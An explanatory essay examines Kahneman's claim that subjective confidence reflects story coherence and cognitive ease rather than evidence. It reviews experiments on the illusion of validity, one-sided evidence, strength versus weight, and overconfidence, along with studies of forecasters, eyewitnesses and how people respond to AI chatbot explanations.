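# Kahneman's claim that confidence is a feeling: coherence, accuracy and expert judgment

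## What Kahneman claimed and how he came to it

Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024) was a psychologist who studied how people judge and decide. He did much of that work with Amos Tversky, and it won him the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics. One of his best-known claims is about subjective confidence, which is how sure a person feels that a judgment is right, not the probability that it is right. Kahneman held that this feeling depends on how coherent a person's story is and how easily it comes to mind, and rather little on how good the evidence is. If so, a stock picker's confidence is a poor guide to whether the stock picker is right, and anyone who relies on experts needs some other way to choose among them.

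### The wording

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman wrote that subjective confidence is a feeling that reflects "the coherence of the information and the cognitive ease of processing it", and is "not a reasoned evaluation of the probability that this judgment is correct". The same year, he adapted the chapter containing this passage for the New York Times Magazine as *Don’t Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011). There he called confidence a feeling "determined mostly by the coherence of the story" and by how readily the story comes to mind, even when the evidence for it is "sparse and unreliable". The word "mostly" leaves room for other causes, including the evidence itself. In an interview for Gallup's *The Truth About How We Think*, he said confidence ought to rest on the quality and quantity of the evidence.

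Coherence here means how well the information a person has in mind fits together into one account. Cognitive ease, which psychologists also call processing fluency, is how effortlessly a person reads, recalls or understands something. Kahneman included both in a model of the mind that distinguishes two kinds of thinking. He used the label System 1 for fast, automatic thinking, such as recognising anger in a face, and System 2 for slow, effortful thinking, such as multiplying 17 by 24. He did not mean that the brain contains two such parts. In *The Marvels and the Flaws of Intuitive Thinking* (Kahneman, 2011), a talk he gave shortly before the book came out, he called the systems "fictitious characters" and defended them as an aid to memory.

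Kahneman attributed subjective confidence to System 1, along with the habit of judging from the information at hand without allowing for what is missing. He called this habit WYSIATI, short for "what you see is all there is". Most people who are told that a woman is intelligent and strong already have an answer to whether she will make a good leader, without considering that the next two adjectives might be "corrupt" and "cruel". Because a few facts are easier to fit together than many, a person who knows little can be more confident than one who knows a good deal.

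### Two sets of army forecasts

Kahneman traced the idea to his national service in Israel. After he had earned a degree in psychology and served a year as an infantry officer, the army moved him to its Psychology Branch, where he sometimes helped assess candidates for officer training. One test, borrowed from the British, was the leaderless group challenge. Eight strangers, wearing numbered tags instead of insignia of rank, had to get themselves and a long log over a wall about six feet high. If the log touched the ground or the wall, or if any man touched the wall, they had to start again. Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who quit, and who stopped working hard after the group rejected his idea. Then they discussed each man and gave him a score.

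The two observers found the candidates easy to score. A man who had led the team over the wall looked like a leader, and they seldom doubted how he would do later. Every few months they compared their forecasts with the opinions of the cadets' commanders at the officer-training school. Kahneman recalled that the forecasts were "better than blind guesses, but not by much". The next day another batch of candidates arrived, and within minutes the observers again felt that they were seeing each man's true nature. Knowing their overall record barely reduced their confidence in their judgment of each new candidate. This reminded Kahneman of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has measured them. He named his own experience the illusion of validity, meaning high confidence in a prediction that fits the information well but is likely to be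 wrong.

This is thin evidence because it is one man's recollection of two observers, published decades later, with no figures for accuracy or confidence. The magazine version is also inconsistent, since Kahneman first says the forecasts were slightly better than guessing and a few paragraphs later calls them "unrelated to the truth".

Better numbers come from the same army's Officer Selection Board, which Kahneman and Tversky (1973) reported on in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, the paper that first defined the illusion of validity in print. The board's assessors were highly experienced officers who tested and watched candidates for several days, whereas the young Kahneman had about an hour at the obstacle field. For the study, the officers added to their usual seven-point ratings a prediction of each successful candidate's final grade in officer training school. Across more than 200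 cases, the predicted grades were distributed almost identically to the real ones, except that the officers predicted failure less often than it happened. They predicted the top two grades exactly as often as the school gave them. Yet all of them knew of research that put the validity of such predictions, their correlation with later results, at only about .20 to .40.

Matching the real distribution is a mistake because a forecaster with imperfect information should shift forecasts toward the average. If a score correlates with an outcome at *r*, the linear predictions with the smallest squared error vary only *r* times as much as the outcomes do. If the board rated a candidate two standard deviations above the mean, and its ratings had a validity of .20 to .40, the best forecast of his final grade would be only 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Forecasts of the very top grade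 should therefore be rare. The spread of the officers' forecasts would have been right only if their foresight had been perfect. In his Nobel lecture, quoted by the economics reference site Econlib, Kahneman said he did not see this principle clearly until he taught statistics, some years after his own army days.

The board's data differ from the obstacle-field story in both who made the judgments and what was measured. They record how extreme the officers' predictions were, but the paper doesn't report how confident the officers felt. Kahneman and Tversky relied on other evidence about confidence, including an experiment in which people felt more confident predicting from two correlated tests than from two uncorrelated ones, although the correlated pair predicts less accurately. The officers did have some predictive ability, with a validity of .20 to .40, and Kahneman himself wrote that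 a test which predicts an important outcome at .20 or .30 is worth using. But their predictions were far more extreme than that validity justified.

### The wealth advisers

Kahneman found a purer case in finance. A firm that advised very wealthy clients invited him to speak, and he asked for data to prepare his talk. The firm sent him the investment results of some 25 advisers for each of eight years, which largely determined their bonuses. He ranked the advisers in each year and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of years, 28 in all. If some advisers had been more skilled than others, the same people would have tended to stay near the top and the correlations would have been positive, but they averaged only .01.

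The evening before the talk, Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler asked some of the firm's top executives to guess the figure. They said "not very high", but none of them expected zero. The advisers reacted blandly to the news the next morning. On the drive to the airport, one executive told Kahneman that he himself had done very well for the firm and that nobody could take that away from him.

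A correlation of zero rules out lasting differences in skill among these advisers. It does not quite rule out skill itself, because 25 equally skilled advisers would produce the same figure. To counter that possibility, Kahneman pointed to research showing that at least two out of three mutual funds do worse than the overall market in any given year. He did not measure the other half of the illusion, the advisers' confidence. His evidence for it is what he saw and heard at a dinner and a seminar. Still, unlike the army cases, the spreadsheet shows people doing skilled and serious work for years at a task where the results gave no sign that anyone was better than anyone else.

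### Three claims in one

The maxim contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others:

1. Coherence and cognitive ease cause the feeling of confidence.
2. The feeling is a poor sign of whether the judgment is right.
3. A listener should not infer from an expert's confidence that the expert knows.

The claim about causes could be true while the claim about accuracy is false. True accounts may well be coherent more often than false ones, and what comes to mind easily is often what a person has met many times. A feeling based entirely on coherence and ease would then rise and fall with accuracy, even if nobody had weighed any evidence. Kahneman granted something close to this for everyday life, writing in the book's introduction that people's confidence in their intuitive beliefs "is usually justified", though not always. His complaint was that people cannot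 recognize the exceptions from the feeling of confidence. In the talk, he said that an expert's sound intuition and a layman's bad guess can feel exactly the same.

The maxim can be read strongly, to mean that confidence carries no information about accuracy, or more weakly, to mean that a listener cannot rely on confidence until he knows how the judge learned the subject. Kahneman's phrasing often suggests the strong reading, as when he wrote that a show of high confidence mainly reveals that the speaker "has constructed a coherent story". His practical advice fits the weaker one. He told readers of the magazine not to accept confident people's view of themselves without some "independent reason to believe that they know what they are talking about", and he worked out with the psychologist Gary Klein what such a reason might be.

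Kahneman also thought it wise to take admissions of uncertainty seriously while discounting declarations of certainty, and he added in parentheses that low confidence "could be more informative". His own exam grading suggests why. As a young professor he marked all of one student's essays before moving on to the next student, found the marks consistent, and trusted them. When he switched to marking everyone's first essay before anyone's second, each student's marks diverged and his confidence dropped. But the new method was better. Under the old one, the first mark had influenced the rest, so the consistency was spurious. His doubt under the new method was justified, because one essay is an unreliable measure of what a student knows.

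Even so, the lopsided advice is inconsistent with the strong reading. Suppose an expert is right in 70% of her judgments overall, but in only 50% of the one-fifth about which she admits doubt. She must then be right in 75% of the rest. If her doubts are informative about her accuracy, the absence of doubt must be informative too, at least a little. Kahneman can still maintain that confidence is less informative than doubt, and that a listener who hears only one confident statement, with no record to compare it with, cannot tell how far to trust it.

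### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can "predict accuracy" in two senses. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a person is well calibrated, things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Discrimination is the degree to which a person is more confident when right than when wrong. Koriat and Adiv (2015), who call discrimination "resolution", write that researchers in judgment and decision-making have concentrated on calibration, while cognitive psychologists who study how people monitor their own memory have concentrated on discrimination. Kahneman helped to build the first of these fields. Researchers in the two fields can therefore form quite different impressions of human confidence from similar data.

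Two hypothetical weather forecasters work in a place where it rains on 70% of days. Forecaster A gives a 70% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B says 95% on half the days, and it rains on 90% of those. On the other half, B says 60%, and it rains on 50%. A common way to grade them is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better.

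| Forecaster | Days | Stated chance of rain | How often it rains | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| B | first half | 95% | 90% | 0.0925 |
| B | second half | 60% | 50% | 0.260 |
| B | all | | | 0.176 |

A's error is 0.3 on the 70% of days when it rains and 0.7 on the other 30%, so A's score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The same calculation gives 0.0925 for one half of B's days and 0.26 for the other, which average to 0.176.

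A is perfectly calibrated. B is overconfident in both kinds of forecast but still has the better score, because B, unlike A, can tell wetter days from drier ones. This ability, called discrimination, improves B's score by 0.04 relative to A's 0.21, while poor calibration worsens it by only about 0.006.

Overconfident judgments can therefore still carry information, so a finding that experts are overconfident does not by itself support the strong reading. B's fault is also easier to correct than A's. A listener who has kept B's record can treat "95%" as 90% and "60%" as 50%, which lowers the score to 0.17. No such correction helps with A, because A gives the same forecast every morning.

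## How a coherent story and mental ease produce confidence

Kahneman claims that coherence and cognitive ease produce confidence. If he is right, people should feel surer when their information fits together better or is easier to read or recall, even if it is no better as evidence. The evidence for coherence is more direct, because most experiments on ease have measured whether people believe a statement, not how sure they are.

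### Two tests that agree

Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1973 that people predict the outcome that most resembles the information they have, and feel more confident the better that outcome fits compared with the alternatives. A student with Bs in two introductory courses looks like a B student. A student with an A and a C has the same average but looks less like a B student, and people are less confident when they predict a B average for that student. Yet under the usual linear model of prediction, the two forecasts are equally reliable.

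To test the idea, they asked people to predict students' grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. They described one pair (creative thinking and symbolic ability) as highly correlated and the other (mental flexibility and systematic reasoning) as uncorrelated, and swapped these labels for half the participants. They said all four tests predicted college performance equally well. People were more confident in predictions from the pair labelled as highly correlated, across the whole range of predicted grades (t = 4.80, df = 129). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the paper doesn't report its size in points of confidence.

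The confidence was misplaced. Suppose each test correlates at *r* with grades, and the two tests correlate at ρ with each other. The best forecast gives them equal weight, and its correlation with grades, *R*, follows from

R² = 2r² / (1 + ρ)

(With everything in standard units, the sum of the two scores has a variance of 2 + 2ρ and a covariance with grades of 2*r*. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the variance gives the formula.) If *r* is .4, then *R* is .42 when ρ is .8 and .57 when ρ is 0. The uncorrelated pair accounts for 32% of the variation in grades. The correlated pair accounts for 18%, hardly more than the 16% for one test alone, because two highly correlated tests measure much the same thing.

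This mistake is understandable, because matching accounts from two witnesses who have never met are good evidence. The match is much weaker evidence if the witnesses have compared notes. The people in this experiment apparently treated the tests' agreement as evidence without discounting it for the reason the tests agreed.

According to the same paper, people are also overconfident in extreme predictions. They are most confident when they predict outstanding success, and more confident when they predict utter failure than when they predict a mediocre result. Forecasts based on imperfect information should seldom be extreme, so people feel most confident about the forecasts most likely to be wrong.

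But confidence also responds to the quality of evidence, as Kahneman's "mostly" allows. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to guess, from short personality sketches, which of nine fields five graduate students had entered. They told one group that such guesses were right about 55% of the time, and another group about 27%. On average, the first group gave their top choice a 70% chance of being right, and the second group gave theirs 56%. Being told that the sketches were poor evidence lowered people's confidence, but only by half as much as the figures warranted.

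### Hearing one side

Outside the laboratory, a person's information is often coherent because it all comes from one side of a dispute. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students six simplified court cases. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest. The store had had him arrested for trespassing when he insisted on talking to staff on the shop floor. For each case, everyone read a paragraph of background, then some students read only one side's arguments while others read both sides'. The arguments added no facts, and a reader could guess most of the arguments from the background.

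Each student estimated how many of 20 jurors had found for the plaintiff, and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true number. Students who had read only one side gave narrower ranges than those who had read both, averaging 10.4 jurors against 11.1. Their ranges should have been wider, because the researchers had repeatedly reminded them that the jurors had read both sides. They were also no more accurate. Those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments missed the jury's actual split by 22 percentage points on average, against 18 for those who had read both sides. Those who had read only the defendant's arguments did as well as those who had read both.

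The result held when another 203 students watched actors deliver the arguments on video. The ranges were 7.9 jurors wide for students who saw one side and 8.6 for those who saw both. The students who saw one side were also slightly less accurate, although that difference could be due to chance.

One-sided evidence had only a small effect on confidence, 0.7 of a juror in each experiment. It had a much larger effect on the estimates themselves. In the video experiment, people who had heard only the plaintiff expected 12.6 votes for him, while those who had heard only the defendant expected 7.7. The direction of the effect on confidence still supports Kahneman, because people who knew they were missing half the argument should have been less sure than people who had heard both sides, but they were slightly surer.

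The students seem to have realised that missing arguments matter. When Brenner and colleagues asked some of them how seeing both sides would affect their confidence, 60% said they would be more confident and only 25% said less. Before estimating the vote, half the students in the same experiment had to rate the unseen side's arguments as weaker or stronger than those they had read. This cut the gap between plaintiff's readers and defendant's readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, they rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker. So the students who skipped this step had probably failed to think about the other side's case rather than dismissed it, which is what Kahneman meant by WYSIATI. The rating step made predictions less one-sided, but the paper gives no ranges for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the step also corrected the students' confidence.

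In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had already linked overconfidence to a similar neglect of contrary evidence. They suggested that people who have chosen an answer look for reasons to justify it and disregard reasons against it.

*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024), a larger and more recent study, supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked 1,261 Americans whether a school whose water supply was drying up should merge with another school or stay separate. A control group of 252 people read three points for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The rest read the neutral point and the three on one side. As the researchers had predicted in hypotheses registered before they collected the data, people with about half the information considered it just as adequate as the control group did,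 and felt just as competent to decide. Their advice depended heavily on which side they had read. Merging was recommended by about 88% of those who read the case for it and 23% of those who read the case against, compared with 55% of the control group.

People with half the information were also more confident in their advice, at 71 out of 100 against 65 for the control group, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. When some of them then read the other side's points, their confidence fell from 71 to 67. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main results because the researchers had not registered them as hypotheses. They had expected the amount of information to make little difference to confidence. Because the school's dilemma had no right answer, nobody can tell whether the extra confidence was misplaced.

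In both studies, people who saw both sides had more to read and more conflict to resolve, so the amount of information alone might explain their doubts. Brenner and colleagues cited earlier work against this explanation. In a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, people grew more confident as they received more information about a case, most of it consistent with what they already had. In research on baseball forecasts, people gave wider ranges for a team's wins when a new statistic conflicted with an earlier one, such as poor hitting after good pitching. Conflict appears to lower confidence, rather than the quantity of information.

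### Strength and weight

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky described the error more precisely in a 1992 paper. They distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how much it should count. In a letter of recommendation, the strength is the warmth of the praise and the weight is the writer's credibility. In a survey, the strength is the size of the majority and the weight is the number of people asked. Griffin and Tversky argued that people focus mainly on strength and don't adjust enough for weight.

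*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report to the US Air Force office that funded the work, includes a draft describing a test. In the test, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, without knowing which side. They saw the results of 12 sets of spins and judged, for each set, the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student whose answers came closest to the correct ones would win $20.

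The correct answers follow from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A head is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails. Each head therefore multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. With three more heads than tails, the odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. The result is the same for three heads and no tails as for ten heads and seven tails.

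| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Students' median judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 77% | 85% |
| 4 | 1 | 77% | 80% |
| 6 | 3 | 77% | 67% |
| 10 | 7 | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

Students were too confident when a small sample was unanimous, and not nearly confident enough when a large sample was mixed. They trusted three heads in a row much more than 19 heads and 14 tails, although the larger sample is better evidence. Across all 12 sets, strength had nearly six times as much effect on their judgments as weight, when the two should have counted equally. The study had only sixteen students, but earlier research had found similar results.

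Three heads in a row make a coherent story, unlike ten heads and seven tails. The experiment therefore supports Kahneman, but it also shows that someone who relies on coherence will be underconfident about a modest pattern in a large body of data. Griffin and Tversky found both overconfidence and underconfidence outside games of chance as well. People playing a series of games in which they could cooperate or compete were overconfident when they predicted the choices of someone they had met briefly, and slightly underconfident when they predicted their own. In his final report on the grant, also called *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1992) wrote that confidence depends on the balance of arguments for and against a hypothesis, with too little regard for the weight of the evidence.

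On this account, confidence is informative because it reflects the strength of the evidence, which is part of what makes evidence good. The students' judgments rose with the surplus of heads when the number of spins stayed the same, but the students largely ignored how much evidence there was.

### Ease

People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have met it before. *Is it all about the feeling* (Stump, Rummel and Voss, 2021) reports that psychologists have replicated this "truth effect" more than 50 times since its discovery in 1977. Printing a statement in stronger contrast to its background can have the same effect. The usual explanation is that people find the statement easy to process, experience the ease as familiarity, and take familiarity as a sign of truth. Ease seems to matter relative to other statements, since one team found the effect only when people saw easy and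 hard statements mixed together.

This solidly supports the view that ease affects belief. It supports Kahneman's claim less directly, because thinking a statement is true differs from being sure of that judgment. Stump and colleagues thought it plausible that ease increases both, but noted that hardly any studies had measured the two together.

Ease and coherence may also be harder to separate than Kahneman's phrasing suggests. Stump and colleagues describe a theory in which a statement is easy to process because it calls up many coherently linked memories. They also describe an experiment in which people's smiling muscles became more active and their frowning muscles relaxed when they read sets of three words with a common theme. If the theory is right, the feeling of ease is partly a feeling of coherence.

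A bolder claim, that hard-to-read text improves reasoning, has failed. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 people the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, not ten. People who read the problems in a faint, hard-to-read font did better. The forum post *Low legibility of Cognitive Reflection Test dramatically improves performance* quotes Kahneman's report in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that 90% of those with a normal font made at least one mistake, against 35% of those with the bad one. The proposed explanation was that difficulty in reading disrupts the easy confidence of System 1 and engages System 2.

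Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Collins, in *The study that just won’t die*, puts the combined sample at 7,365 people. The hard-to-read font did not change how many problems people solved. It slowed them down slightly, but Meyer and colleagues found little sign that it made them reason more analytically. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, whether or not people were good with numbers.

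These failures remove a piece of evidence that Kahneman used to connect ease with careless thinking, and they suggest that making something harder to read doesn't correct overconfidence. They don't undermine the truth effect, which concerns belief rather than problem-solving.

### Longer explanations from AI

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, allow another kind of test because researchers can change a model's explanation while keeping its answer the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers to exam and trivia questions from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. In one set of experiments, 179 people estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only a statement such as "I am somewhat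 sure".

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. People probably found a fuller story more convincing, and few of them knew the subjects well enough to check it. Cognitive ease is an unlikely reason for the added confidence, since a long text takes more work to read than a short one.

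People were also much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the wording matched the probability the model had computed for its answer, people's confidence followed the answers' accuracy more closely. So expressed doubt can help people judge whether an answer is right, provided the doubt is well founded.

Confidence gained from a machine can also have some basis. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer and its stated confidence. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, while their own confidence rose from 69% to 85%, so only about half of the increase in confidence was justified.

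### Kahneman and the priming studies

Kahneman's own confidence in research on priming is a well-documented example of confidence that came from coherence. Priming is the influence of a word or object on what people think or do shortly afterwards, and *Thinking, Fast and Slow* has a chapter on it. In the chapter's best-known experiment, John Bargh and colleagues had students unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle", and reported that they then walked more slowly down a corridor. Kahneman told readers that "disbelief is not an option".

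By 2012 another team had failed to replicate the walking study, and Kahneman wrote to researchers in the field that he saw "a train wreck looming". Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan (2017), in *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck*, later examined the chapter's sources. They put the median statistical power of 31 studies, meaning the probability that a study will detect a real effect, at 57%, and considered even that an overestimate. At 57%, about 18 of the 31 should have produced a statistically significant result, but all 31 did. If the studies were independent and each had that much power, the chance of this would be about one in 37 million. Researchers had probably left their failures unpublished or analysed their data in several ways until they got a significant result.

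Kahneman replied in the comments under the post. "I placed too much faith in underpowered studies," he wrote. He said he had been persuaded by "the unanimity and coherence of the results reported by many laboratories". He had known that the samples were small, and he saw the irony, since his first paper with Tversky, published in 1971, had warned researchers against trusting small samples. In Griffin and Tversky's terms, he had responded to the strength of the evidence and neglected its weight. Like the correlated tests, the results agreed for a reason that made their agreement less informative. If laboratories publish only their successes, their published results will agree whether or not the effect exists.

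He defended part of his reasoning, writing that people should accept a surprising conclusion when many studies in reputable journals support it, as they should with climate change, provided that all the relevant results have been published. His concession doesn't undermine the experiments on correlated tests, one-sided evidence and coin spins, because they don't depend on the priming of behaviour.

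Kahneman concluded that priming effects could not be as large or as robust as he had claimed, but he still believed that words and images can prime people's actions, and he admitted that he remained attached to every study he had cited. In *Daniel Kahneman — Dyads, And Other Mysteries*, Walker read back to him a later lecture in which he said that "the evidence is gone" but that he could not think of one important opinion he had changed after losing faith in these studies.

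## How well confidence predicts accuracy

Kahneman's misplaced faith in priming is a single case, so it can't show that confidence is generally a poor sign of accuracy. Testing that requires many judgments with known answers. Studies of this kind have often found overconfidence, but there is much less evidence that confidence fails to rise with accuracy, which the strong reading of Kahneman's maxim requires.

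### A little knowledge

In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people the case file of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old war veteran, in four instalments. Eight were clinical psychologists and the rest were students. After each instalment they answered the same multiple-choice questions about Kidd and estimated their chance of being right. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20%. Plous reports in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that after the first instalment they were right 26% of the time and 33% confident. After the last, their confidence had risen to 53% but their accuracy only to 28%. The psychologists did not differ significantly from the undergraduates. Because everyone judged the same man, the study is weak evidence about how clinicians do across a range of patients.

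Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, asked 86 undergraduates to diagnose a dozen invented patients. The students chose among four possible diseases for each patient, then saw more symptoms and chose again. One group had no medical information, a second studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third kept the sheet throughout. On average, confidence exceeded accuracy by 33 percentage points in the group that studied the sheet for five minutes, 16 in the group with no information, and 6 in the group that kept the sheet.

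Part of that gap came from lower accuracy. The five-minute group was right 9 points less often than either of the others, so it was only about 7 points more confident than the group that had seen nothing. In a second experiment, the same students could stop whenever they liked. Accuracy no longer differed reliably between the groups, but the five-minute group was still the most overconfident. It asked for more symptoms at the first opportunity for 42% of patients, against 60% in each of the other groups. None of these students were doctors, and the third group had notes to consult rather than expertise. The result still fits Kahneman's view that a few facts can make a more satisfying story than many.

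### Finance chiefs and political experts

For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers of American companies, every quarter for ten years. They asked the executives to predict the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year, and to give a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so in 36% of more than 13,300 forecasts. The executives' ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of historical one-year returns spanned 42.2 points.

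These forecasts provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, and one crash could make all their forecasts wrong. But even in the calmest quarters, only 59% of the ranges contained the actual return. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) later found that the executives' central forecasts were unbiased, so they were too sure of their forecasts rather than too optimistic about the market.

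Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to other people, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, which they call overprecision. The first two can reverse depending on the difficulty of the task. On easy tasks, people underestimate how well they did but wrongly believe they did better than others. On hard tasks, they overestimate how well they did but wrongly believe they did worse than others. Overprecision appears to be the most persistent of the three.

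Philip Tetlock found a similar problem among political experts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They gave probabilities for sets of outcomes, such as whether something would increase, decrease or stay the same. Overall, their forecasts were about as accurate as giving every outcome an equal chance, and less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. Experts who explained events through one big idea made more extreme and less accurate forecasts than those who drew on several ideas. A single theory makes for a coherent story, so this is roughly what Kahneman would predict.

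### The dispute over trick questions

Much of the laboratory evidence for overconfidence came from quizzes, and in 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued that the selection of quiz questions made people look overconfident. Suppose someone judges which of two cities is larger by picking the one with the better-known football club. The rule works for 80% of all pairs of cities, and he is 80% confident when he uses it. But quiz writers like questions with surprising answers, and in their quiz the rule works for only 60% of the pairs. He now looks overconfident by 20 percentage points, although his confidence matches the rule's accuracy across all pairs.

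In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) tested this argument by pooling studies that used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. In some studies, the researchers had drawn questions at random from a defined set, such as all the countries of the world. In the others, they had chosen questions some other way or had not explained how.

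| Questions | Groups of participants | Average confidence | Answers right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 95 | 73% | 64% | 9 points |
| Drawn at random | 35 | 73% | 72% | 1 point |

People were equally confident in both kinds of quiz. They just got fewer of the selected questions right.

Kahneman and Tversky had answered an earlier version of this argument in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996). They argued that using randomly chosen questions removes overconfidence only when the questions are fairly easy, and they cited studies in which people were substantially overconfident about slightly harder ones. They also pointed out that people are overconfident when they forecast recessions or diagnose patients, where nobody has picked the questions to mislead them.

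Juslin and his co-authors then compared quizzes of equal difficulty. When people got 65% right, they were overconfident by 10 points on selected questions and by 5 on random ones. Both sides were therefore partly right, because selection matters even at equal difficulty, and some overconfidence remains on hard questions drawn at random.

Juslin and colleagues attributed much of that remainder to statistical artifacts. If several groups all have a true accuracy of 75% and a confidence of 75%, luck will raise some groups' scores to 80% and lower others' to 70%. The unlucky groups will look overconfident and the lucky ones underconfident, even though they all judged their accuracy correctly. The confidence scale adds to the illusion because, with two possible answers, it runs only from 50% to 100%. A person who is purely guessing can therefore misreport confidence only upwards, and a person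 who is certain can misreport it only downwards. After the researchers corrected their own laboratory's data for both artifacts, difficulty no longer had a statistically significant effect on overconfidence.

They thought that this result, if correct, refuted Griffin and Tversky's theory that people attend to the strength of evidence and neglect its weight. That conclusion is too strong, because the effect of difficulty was only one support for the theory. Another was the coin experiment, which compared people's judgments with exact probabilities and so did not depend on the choice of quiz questions.

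Gigerenzer also argued that overconfidence disappears when people estimate how many of their answers are right. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this observation. In a study of students' knowledge of psychology, 72% of answers were right and the students' average confidence in each answer was 81%, yet they guessed that they had got only 63% right. Kahneman and Tversky explained that people judging a single case look at its details and neglect how often they have been right in similar cases. This is how the young Kahneman could trust each new forecast he made about a cadet while knowing that his forecasts had a poor record. They added that single cases often matter. When a surgeon is 99% confident that a patient will recover, the patient has reason to be upset if surgeons with that much confidence are right only 75% of the time.

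The evidence that people are generally overconfident about facts is therefore much weaker than the early quizzes suggested. The evidence from ranges has held up better. Juslin and his co-authors conceded that people are more overconfident when they give ranges than when they choose between two answers, although they attributed most of the difference to random error in judgment. The finance chiefs were not answering questions chosen to trick them, and their 80% ranges for the stock market were too narrow, missing 64% of the time. The cause of that error makes little difference to a shareholder who relies on them.

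### Where confidence tracks accuracy

In one experiment that Plous describes, people judged which of two causes of death was more common in the United States and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds of between 10,000 and a million to 1, they were right 85 to 90% of the time. Both sets of odds were much too high, but a listener would still have reason to trust the second set of answers more.

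Some professionals judge their own accuracy well. In Plous's comparison, weather forecasters' stated chances of rain or snow closely matched how often it fell, while doctors judging whether patients had pneumonia were substantially overconfident. Like the forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers show little or no overconfidence. All three groups regularly find out whether they were right.

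Eyewitnesses get no such training, yet their confidence can be a good guide too. American courts have increasingly accepted that a witness's confidence in picking a suspect from a line-up reveals little about whether the witness is right. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, considered this reasonable for the line-ups that police once commonly ran. But they found a strong relationship between confidence and accuracy when the police follow good procedures. As Wixted and Wells define them, these require that:

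- the line-up contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out;
- the witness hears beforehand that the offender may not be there;
- the officer running the line-up doesn't know who the suspect is;
- someone records the witness's confidence at the time of the identification.

Without these safeguards, a highly confident identification is much less reliable. In Kahneman's terms, this is because a suspect who stands out is easy to pick whether or not he is guilty, so the ease no longer depends on the witness's memory. The timing of the confidence judgment matters because witnesses who were unsure at the line-up have sometimes become certain by the trial and helped to convict innocent people.

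Researchers disagree about how well confidence predicts accuracy after a poor line-up. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* describes a commentary by Laura Mickes, Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund, who argued from the same analyses that confidence can indicate accuracy even then. They suggested that a jury may learn more from the witness's confidence than from whether the police followed the ideal procedure.

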